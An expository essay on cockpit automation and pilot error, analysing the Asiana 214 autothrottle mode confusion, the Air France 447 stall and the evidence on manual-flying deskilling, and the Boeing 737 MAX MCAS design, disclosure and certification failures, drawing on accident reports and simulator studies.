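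According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the crew mismanaged the descent after a controller asked them to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, which left them well above the normal 3° descent path. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change (FLCH), a mode that takes the aircraft to whatever altitude is set on the panel. He expected it to reduce thrust. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude the aircraft would need if they abandoned the landing. The 777 was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

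The trainee reacted quickly by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed.

| What the pilot did | Autothrottle mode on the display | Effect on thrust | What the pilot expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descended on autopilot | SPD (speed) | Autothrottle adjusted it to hold the selected speed | The same |
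| Selected FLCH with 3,000 feet set | THR (thrust) | Increased for a climb | Idle thrust and a faster descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | HOLD | Stayed at idle | Autothrottle would resume control of speed |
| Called for the flight director to be switched off | HOLD | Stayed at idle | Autothrottle was still controlling speed |

The last row involves a rule that could have prevented the accident. Each pilot's flight director, the steering cue described earlier, has its own switch. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* explains that switching off both, with the autopilot already off, would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. It would then have held the approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana crews had an informal habit of turning both switches off for a visual approach and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on, but on this flight the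 two were never off at the same time. Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention the rule.

The trainee also believed that the autothrottle would always prevent the speed from falling too low. A feature called wake-up could switch the autothrottle on when the aircraft became too slow, but not in HOLD. The display highlighted the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

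At 500 feet the speed was correct and the aircraft was only slightly high, but the engines were at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach, but they continued. NTSB investigators told the Flight Safety Foundation that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. At 90 feet and 110 knots the instructor called out "speed" and added full power. At the same angle of attack, a wing at 110 knots produces only about 64% of the lift it produces at 137, and the aircraft could no longer climb away.

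The NTSB attributed the accident more to the crew than to the design. It found that the probable cause was that the crew managed the descent poorly, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored speed inadequately, and decided too late to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with the inadequate description of that complexity in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Other contributing factors included fatigue, poor supervision and poor communication in the cockpit.

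Neither Asiana nor Boeing was satisfied with the NTSB's findings. According to AIN (2014), Asiana called the autothrottle inadequate and said the low-speed alert left too little time to recover, while Boeing pointed to "numerous cues", both visual and tactile. AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* reports that Boeing disputed the finding about complexity. The same problem had come up before. A FlightGlobal report reposted on PPRuNe describes a test pilot who expected an autothrottle in hold mode to re-engage automatically, or "wake up", and eventually had to add power himself. After test flights on the 787 in 2011, EASA noted that pilots might see the lack of a wake-up in this mode as an inconsistency. At Asiana, a ground instructor had warned the trainee's class that the autothrottle would not wake up in hold mode, but the airline neither changed its manuals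 nor raised the matter with Boeing.

The NTSB's order of blame is defensible, because the crew did not need to understand HOLD to save the aircraft. Checking the airspeed or following the 500-foot rule would have been enough. But the design helps explain why nobody was watching the speed. The busy crew had left speed control to the autothrottle, and an ordinary action by the trainee had switched off both that control and its backup.

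### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mode annunciators are necessary, but the evidence that they prevent mode confusion is weak. At San Francisco, the display showed the correct mode and three pilots missed it. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined 234 incidents from 2012 in which US airline crews reported unexpected behaviour by the automation. In 149 of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic controllers spotted 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. Such reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how common these events are, but they suggest that many crews learn of a problem too late. Trippe and Mauro want displays that show where the aircraft will go as currently programmed. Such a display would address the problem more directly than another mode code, but their study did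 not test one.

With **spoken callouts**, the pilot flying announces each new mode so that the other pilot can check it and object if necessary. Asiana required this, but the trainee did not call out "flight level change" and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. The NTSB investigators thought, plausibly, that a callout could have drawn attention to the selection. Callouts cannot help when neither pilot has seen the change, as with the autothrottle's move to HOLD. Pilots are also most likely to forget them when they are busy.

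**Fewer modes** would give pilots less to learn. The simulator study offers some support, since pilots became proficient with only some of the available modes. Mauro and colleagues found that understanding fell as the automation became more complex, but they doubt that designers can simplify it much, because air traffic and weather are complex. They recommend teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training and to hold a special review of how the aircraft controls speed. The case for training is weaker here, because one class at Asiana had already heard about the exception.

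**Low-speed protection in every mode** has the strongest case because it does not depend on the crew knowing which mode they are in. An automatic system can add power or lower the nose, as angle-of-attack protection did on the Air France A321 near Paris. A warning alone leaves the pilots to act, so it has to come earlier. The 777's designers intended its low-speed warning to prevent stalls in cruise, where there is plenty of height to recover. The NTSB recommended a warning that takes account of speed, height and engine response time. Better protection would probably have saved Asiana 214, though frozen sensors can make it respond wrongly, as at Bilbao.

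Analysts use **formal checking** to look for possible mode confusion before an aircraft flies. They describe the automation as a state machine, a list of its modes and the events that switch it between them. They write a second, simpler state machine for what a pilot can know from the displays and manuals. A computer then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and reports any point where the pilot's version predicts the wrong next mode. The computer scientist John Rushby used this approach on a known problem with altitude capture in the MD-88, an older airliner, and the software found the sequence that had surprised crews.

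The 777 shows why the pilot's version has to include the manuals. An analyst who checked only whether the display distinguished HOLD from speed mode would find nothing wrong, even though Boeing's manuals did not cover what happens when both flight directors are switched off. A simpler method is to measure the automation's complexity. According to MITRE (2021), Vakil and Hansman (2000) did this for cockpit automation with a standard software measure that counts the independent paths through a program. Both methods can expose a confusing design, but neither can show whether a tired pilot will look at the display.

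**Certification rules** now make some of these remedies compulsory in the United States. The FAA revised 14 CFR 25.1329, its rule on autopilots, autothrottles and flight directors, in 2006, partly because of accidents and incidents in which crews had struggled with automation. The rule requires a display of the current mode, any armed modes and any changes between modes, and a switch's position does not count as a display. It also requires a way to keep the automation from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed. A second rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, followed in 2013 and covers cockpit equipment more generally. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously where its behaviour matters to the crew's tasks, and it must allow the crew to intervene.

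The rules closely follow Sarter and Woods's diagnosis and Billings's earlier demand that the pilot be kept informed, but there is little direct evidence of how many accidents they prevent. In *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006), the FAA calculated that the autopilot rule would justify its cost if it averted seven accidents in 34 years, but admitted that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents. The 2006 rule applies only to new designs and some modifications, so airliner types certified before it, such as the 777, the type that crashed at San Francisco, can keep flying with their original modes.

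## Air France 447 and whether pilots lose the skill to fly by hand

Engineers call it a takeover when an operator resumes a task that automation was doing, as pilots sometimes must when the automation stops working. On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died when it hit the sea.

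Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after automation has removed the practice. Experiments show that pilots who seldom fly by hand fly less accurately, but this accident does not prove deskilling, though people often cite it as proof. Surprise explains part of what the crew did, and neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they may never have learned how.

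### How the speed readings failed

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and ports on the fuselage measure the still-air pressure. The difference between the two increases with speed. The A330 has three Pitot probes, all electrically heated, but some high clouds contain so many ice crystals that they collect inside a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. The probe usually clears within a minute or two.

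BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives an example similar to the accident flight. If ice makes an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet appear to be flying at Mach 0.3 instead of Mach 0.8, its indicated speed falls from 272 knots to 97. The altitude reading also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct it.

Having three probes protects against the failure of one, but a single cloud can block all three. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. They reject a speed that differs too much from the others, but if the remaining two disagree, they reject those as well and switch to alternate law, which on this flight removed the stall protection. They also switch to alternate law if the speed they are using falls suddenly.

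Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing. Air France began fitting a newer model of probe on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off with the old model. EASA had reviewed earlier icing cases and decided not to make the change compulsory.

### The last four minutes

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours and was standing in for the captain, although his colleague had more than twice his experience. It was night, and they were in cloud and light turbulence.

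The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, and the autothrust followed. The aircraft rolled to the right, and the co-pilot pulled his stick back and to the left. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". By then the nose was rising towards 11°, and the aircraft soon climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

An aircraft can climb that fast at cruising altitude only by giving up speed. If thrust just balances drag, the exchange is:

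speed² after = speed² before − 2 × g × height gained

An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 461 knots. A climb of 3,000 feet, roughly what flight 447 made, would reduce that to about 380 knots. Flight 447 lost more speed because its engines initially produced less thrust than it needed even for level flight. It also had little speed to spare, because an A330's angle of attack in cruise is only about 1.5° below the value that sets off the stall warning.

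The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, moved to 13° nose-up over the next minute and stayed there.

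The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. All three speed displays were working again within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, so the original fault had ended while the aircraft was still near its highest point.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was then passing 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40°. The BEA thought that soon afterwards only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation might have recovered control. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water with its nose 16° up, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

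Alternate law removed both the stall protection and a physical clue that the aircraft was slowing. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold height as the speed falls. An A330 in alternate law needs no such pull, and without enough thrust it can slow into a stall with nobody touching the stick.

### Three design features that made recovery harder

**The stall warning stopped when the stall became severe.** The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which are reliable only in a strong airflow. To prevent false alarms, Airbus had programmed the computers to ignore these sensors when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. Flight 447's stall was so deep that its measured speeds fell below that limit. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice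 he responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

This logic did not cause the stall. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds, without either co-pilot mentioning it, when the logic first silenced it. The logic probably hindered the captain more, because he returned within seconds of the warning stopping and then heard it start and stop. But the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover.

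An Airbus's two sidesticks do not move together, so one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his stick, especially at night. Boeing's control columns are linked, so each pilot can see and feel the other's inputs. On Air France 447, the co-pilot who was not flying could read the climb from his instruments, but he may not have known that his colleague was still pulling back on the stick. He briefly took control about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and his colleague took it back without saying so. Later they both moved their sticks at once.

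Linked sticks would probably have made the pulling easier to notice. But the co-pilot could already see its result, and his requests to descend had not led to a descent. The BEA noted that it is difficult for one pilot to observe the other's stick, but did not recommend linking the two.

**The flight director came back by itself.** On the A330, the flight director's steering cue normally appears as two crossbars on the main display. The bars disappear when the computers lose reliable data and return about a second after the data recover, but the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot switches them back on. On flight 447, the bars returned in a mode that aimed to hold a particular vertical speed. Just before the long stall warning, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so the bars directed the pilots to raise the nose when they needed to lower it.

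It is uncertain whether the co-pilot followed the flight director bars. The recorder did not store their position, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. On average he held the nose close to the reconstructed bar or slightly above it, and the BEA considered it likely that the bars influenced him. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but this crew never began that procedure.

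### What surprise can explain

The BEA regarded surprise in the first few seconds as a normal reaction for any crew. The co-pilot's altimeter reading had just dropped by about 300 feet, and he had wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time. His first pull on the stick is therefore also fairly easy to understand, but it is harder to explain why he kept pulling.

The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. A fault message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and he may have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of excess speed. Pilots learn in theory classes that flying too fast can cause such shaking, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. Almost a minute after the stall warning began, he said he had the impression they had speed. He then pulled the thrust levers back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have believed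 that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only in normal law.

Both co-pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but there they knew the failure was coming and saw no fault messages. On flight 447 the messages came in quick succession, and none indicated that the speeds disagreed. The crew noticed the loss of speed readings within seconds but did not connect it with the procedure they had practised.

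The BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that other crews had reacted in much the same way. None carried out the emergency manoeuvre for it, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Because these flights had stayed close to their flight paths, Airbus, the airline and the authorities had treated the risk as under control. Flight 447, unlike the others, climbed steeply, so a complete explanation has to account for how the crew handled the aircraft as well as their failure to recognise the problem.

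Simulator experiments support the idea that surprise itself impairs performance. NASA researchers gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a Boeing 747 simulator, including stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways when the events were presented as they are in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events were unexpected.

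In a simulator experiment reported in 2017 by Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots practised stall recovery and then faced both an expected and an unexpected stall. More of them departed from the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected, so recent practice did not remove the effect of surprise. The effect may be larger in flight, because a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency.

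Another NASA experiment came closer to what happened on flight 447. While sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator, the researchers blocked the whole system that measures air pressure, making every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Without telling the pilots, they had also switched off the alerts that normally identify such a failure.

All but one of the pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better.

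None of the pilots in the experiment knew what was coming, so the results cannot separate the effects of surprise from those of poor knowledge. They do show that experienced pilots can take a long time to work out that their airspeed reading is false. Most of the pilots still lowered the nose when the warning sounded, unlike the co-pilot flying the Air France aircraft.

### What lack of practice can explain

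Most research on manual flying has tested a different skill from the one this crew needed. In these studies, pilots fly an approach on raw data (basic instrument readings without the flight director's steering cues), and researchers measure how far they stray from the correct path.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, described a test of 30 pilots from US airlines. They flew five manoeuvres in a simulator: a take-off, an approach, a holding pattern, an abandoned landing and an engine failure during take-off. They had no autothrottle, flight director, map or briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. The averages ranged from below 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2 for the take-off. Yet every pilot had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a series of these manoeuvres on raw data.

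The grades are better evidence of overconfidence than of decline, because the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots. Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make many, which does not fit a simple link between practice and skill. But the study included only 12 wide-body pilots, and they had more experience with older, less automated aircraft, which may have offset their lack of recent landings.

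The 16 pilots in the 747 experiment averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The researchers tested the pilots' control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that flying without automation requires. To test that thinking, they had the pilots navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had kept up.

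| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Staying lined up with the runway on raw data | 1 of 16 |
| Staying on the descent path on raw data | 2 of 16 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Respecting the minimum height on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

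The pilots could still control the aircraft and operate the radio equipment. Their more serious errors came from not keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Only one completed the whole navigation exercise without a significant error.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. One explanation is that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they think about something else while it flies. But poor navigators may also find it harder to stay engaged, and 16 pilots are too few to show which explanation is right.

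Later research found clearer signs that control skills fade too. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. The researchers chose nearly all of them at random because volunteers tend to be the more skilful pilots. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Towards the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to fly the approach by hand.

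Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a licence. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 5% of the time. The accuracy measurements are more convincing because the captains' typical error was more than twice that of the first officers. The 747 pilots may have appeared to keep their control skills because that experiment counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so it would have missed smaller losses of accuracy.

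The captains were also 20 years older on average, and they flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience or time since flight school.

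That agrees with Matthew Ebbatson's 2009 research, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise. He found that manual flying in the few weeks before a test mattered more than a pilot's total career hours. Together, these results make it likely that even very experienced pilots need regular practice to fly accurately by hand.

They explain less about flight 447. The co-pilots lost control in thin air, where the aircraft has little margin above the stall, and under control laws that behaved differently in roll and pitch. The cause was not that they had forgotten how to follow an approach path. Their stall training had been at low altitude, and they had expected the warning. The BEA thought this lack of high-altitude training had amplified the effect of surprise, so the two explanations are compatible. More hand-flown landings might have made the movements of the co-pilot at the controls gentler,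 but they would not have taught him how quickly a climb uses up speed at 35,000 feet.

### What comparing different pilots cannot show

Cross-sectional studies such as Gillen's and Haslbeck's test each pilot once, so they can show that long-haul pilots fly less accurately than short-haul pilots, but not that any individual has become worse. Because airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, long-haul pilots may also differ in age, training, fatigue or interest in hand flying, and balancing captains and first officers cannot remove all these differences. A single test also cannot show how quickly skill fades or how much practice would restore it.

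To answer those questions, researchers would have to test the same pilots repeatedly, preferably after randomly assigning some to extra manual flying. In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. This matches the pattern among the 747 pilots. But the pilots in the experiment had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year watching an autopilot and still make some landings by hand.

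### Changes to equipment and training

Some remedies reduce the need for pilots to take over. Air France replaced all the older probes within two weeks of the accident, and EASA later banned that model from the A330 and A340. The BEA asked for a review of how the stall warning behaves at low measured speeds, and for a flight director that disappears or gives suitable guidance during a stall warning. It also asked regulators to consider a dedicated alert when the computers detect this kind of airspeed failure, and a direct display of the angle of attack. These changes would help even a badly surprised crew by removing misleading cues and making the problem easier to recognise.

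Another remedy is upset-recovery training, in which pilots learn to prevent and correct stalls and extreme attitudes. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. In the United States, a 2013 rule gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets, and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Such training is much closer to what the crew of flight 447 needed than ordinary approach practice is. Crews almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude, so a simulator is the only practical place to learn how.

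Surprise is harder to train for because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, even when the instructor varies the failure, its timing and the messages that come with it. The BEA criticised exercises that crews already knew and recommended adding unexpected events. The experiments on surprise give good reason to vary the scenarios, but they do not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a real emergency.

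Regulators have also encouraged more manual flying on ordinary flights. In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, including handling the aircraft after automation disconnects. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and hesitated to intervene. The FAA urged airlines that year to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and EASA gave similar advice in a safety bulletin that it later revised. Neither recommendation was binding. In 2019 several countries, including the United States, asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to address pilots' dependence on automation.

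The evidence supports more manual practice, but the kind of practice matters. Pilots who follow a flight director by hand practise moving the controls, but the computer still calculates the corrections. Flying on raw data, without the flight director, also requires them to read the instruments and choose the corrections themselves. Raw-data flying adds to both pilots' workload, so a quiet approach in good weather is a better time for it than a busy arrival. Pilots can practise the mental skills with the autopilot on by working out the next descent or turn before they look at the computer's solution, though nobody has yet shown how much this would help.

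### Recency in aviation and nuclear power

A recency requirement is a rule that a licence holder must have performed the task within a set period before the present. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and may do so in an approved simulator. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter and pass an operating test every year. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, so the main difference is that the aviation rule counts two short phases of flight as recent practice, while the nuclear rule counts time on duty.

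Neither recency rule measures how well someone recognises an unexpected failure and takes over. A pilot can meet the landing requirement with no more than a few minutes of hand flying, and none at altitude. A reactor operator can complete the required shifts while the plant runs steadily and nothing needs correcting. The operating test does examine how reactor operators handle faults, but they know they are being tested.

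The minimum number of landings required of pilots is also low compared with how much the pilots in the experiments flew. At the rate Haslbeck and colleagues recorded, the average long-haul captain would make about ten landings in 90 days, more than three times the requirement, and the captains also had four simulator sessions a year. Even so, about a quarter of them flew outside the licensing limits.

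The crew of flight 447 had also met the rules. The co-pilot who was flying had logged 191 hours, eight take-offs and seven landings in the previous three months. His colleague had flown the outward leg to Rio four days before the accident to keep his recent experience up to date.

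## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation the pilots were not told about

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had been trying to counter the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which their manuals did not describe. MCAS lowered the nose automatically when a sensor showed the aircraft close to a stall, and on that flight the sensor was wrong. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, so ignorance of the system cannot fully explain the second crash.

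### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. At high angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2020) explains that this made the control column lighter to pull near a stall than the regulations allow. Pilots seldom fly near a stall, but Boeing could not certify the aircraft without fixing the problem, so it made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS.

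MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Pilots normally trim the aircraft by using a switch on the control wheel to set the stabiliser's angle, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without any force on the column. When MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose where it was, which makes the column feel heavier, as the rules require.

The original version worked like this:

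1. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS began to trim nose-down.
3. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27° a second, by up to 2.5° at low speed, which takes a little over nine seconds.
4. When the angle of attack fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
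5. If the pilot used the trim switch, MCAS stopped. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

With a sensor stuck at a high value, the last step kept repeating, because each correction by the pilot reset the system to issue another full command. This was management by exception, but the pilot's objection stopped the system for only five seconds.

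Boeing first planned MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where about 0.6° of stabiliser movement was enough. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the air flows over the tail with less force, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. The new limit was 2.5°, about four times the old one. This limit applied to each command separately, so two commands that the pilot did not correct would move the stabiliser 5°.

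Pulling the column back did not stop MCAS. On the 737, a switch operated by the column normally cuts off automatic trim that opposes the pilot's pull, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that switch because it was supposed to work while a pilot was pulling. The pilot could still oppose MCAS with the elevators, but after several MCAS commands the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they had to trim by cranking a wheel by hand. On the earlier 737 NG, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim.

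### Why the manuals left it out

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the crew manual and training. He argued that it operated far outside normal flight and that pilots would not notice it. The FAA agreed.

Boeing argued on engineering grounds that pilots did not need to know why a stabiliser was moving by itself, because they already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser. It also had a commercial reason not to describe the new flight-control function in the manual, since doing so might have led regulators to ask for more training. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to convert to the MAX with a short computer-based course, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

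In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about how MCAS worked at low speed. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

The checklist was a poor substitute for explaining MCAS to pilots. It described a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS stopped after about nine seconds or when the pilot trimmed. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because another function on both the NG and the MAX adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes. After the crashes, Boeing reworded the checklist to cover stabiliser movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, even if it is not continuous.

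### Lion Air 610

A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, so it read about 20° too high. The flight before the accident had the same fault, but its crew survived, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit. The captain noticed the automatic nose-down trim and turned it off with the cutout switches. The problem returned when the captain turned the trim back on, so the captain switched it off for the rest of the flight.

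That crew reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings after landing, but not the continuous stall warning or their use of the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The defect entry was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault before the next flight, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019).

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the accident flight, drawing on the preliminary accident reports. As the nose lifted for take-off, the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side. His speed and altitude readings were lower than the co-pilot's. The crew asked a controller for their altitude and later their speed.

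When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. Pilots who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted would have had good reason to leave them extended. The crew retracted them again, and MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

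For most of that time the captain countered each movement. He then handed control to the co-pilot, whose corrections were too short to undo the last few commands, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell MAX pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist if false sensor data caused nose-down trim. The order did not mention MCAS, though Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. In a note in the order, the FAA added that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches.

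Shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° more than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the co-pilot's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, moving the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the trim scale. The captain corrected only a little of this. A second MCAS command moved it to 0.4, and he trimmed it back to 2.3. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the checklist required.

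This disabled MCAS but left the stabiliser at only half its original setting, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was accelerating past its maximum operating speed. Air loads on the tail make the manual trim wheel harder to turn as speed rises, and the co-pilot reported that manual trim was not working.

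The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had probably turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft dived.

### How the safety assessment relied on the pilots

Manufacturers rate the effects of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the more reliable the equipment has to be, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which covers failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A single sensor was acceptable under that rating.

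The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed they would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once and follow the memorised checklist. Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the pilots did not also have to deal with the stick shaker or with disagreement between the two sides' instruments.

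Response time mattered because MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In that time MCAS could move the stabiliser about 1.1°. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5°, and had judged the result catastrophic.

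On the real flights, the sensor fault set off several alerts before MCAS moved the stabiliser, so the crews were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments when the nose began to drop. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt either accident crew to run the stabiliser checklist immediately. It also found that the crews of all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

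After the first crash, the FAA took the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight as evidence that an average crew, unaware of the problem, could handle it with existing procedures. This was weak evidence for a general conclusion, because one crew had coped, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and the other had not. An FAA risk analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a design change, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA relied on its November order while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

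### Where the investigators disagreed

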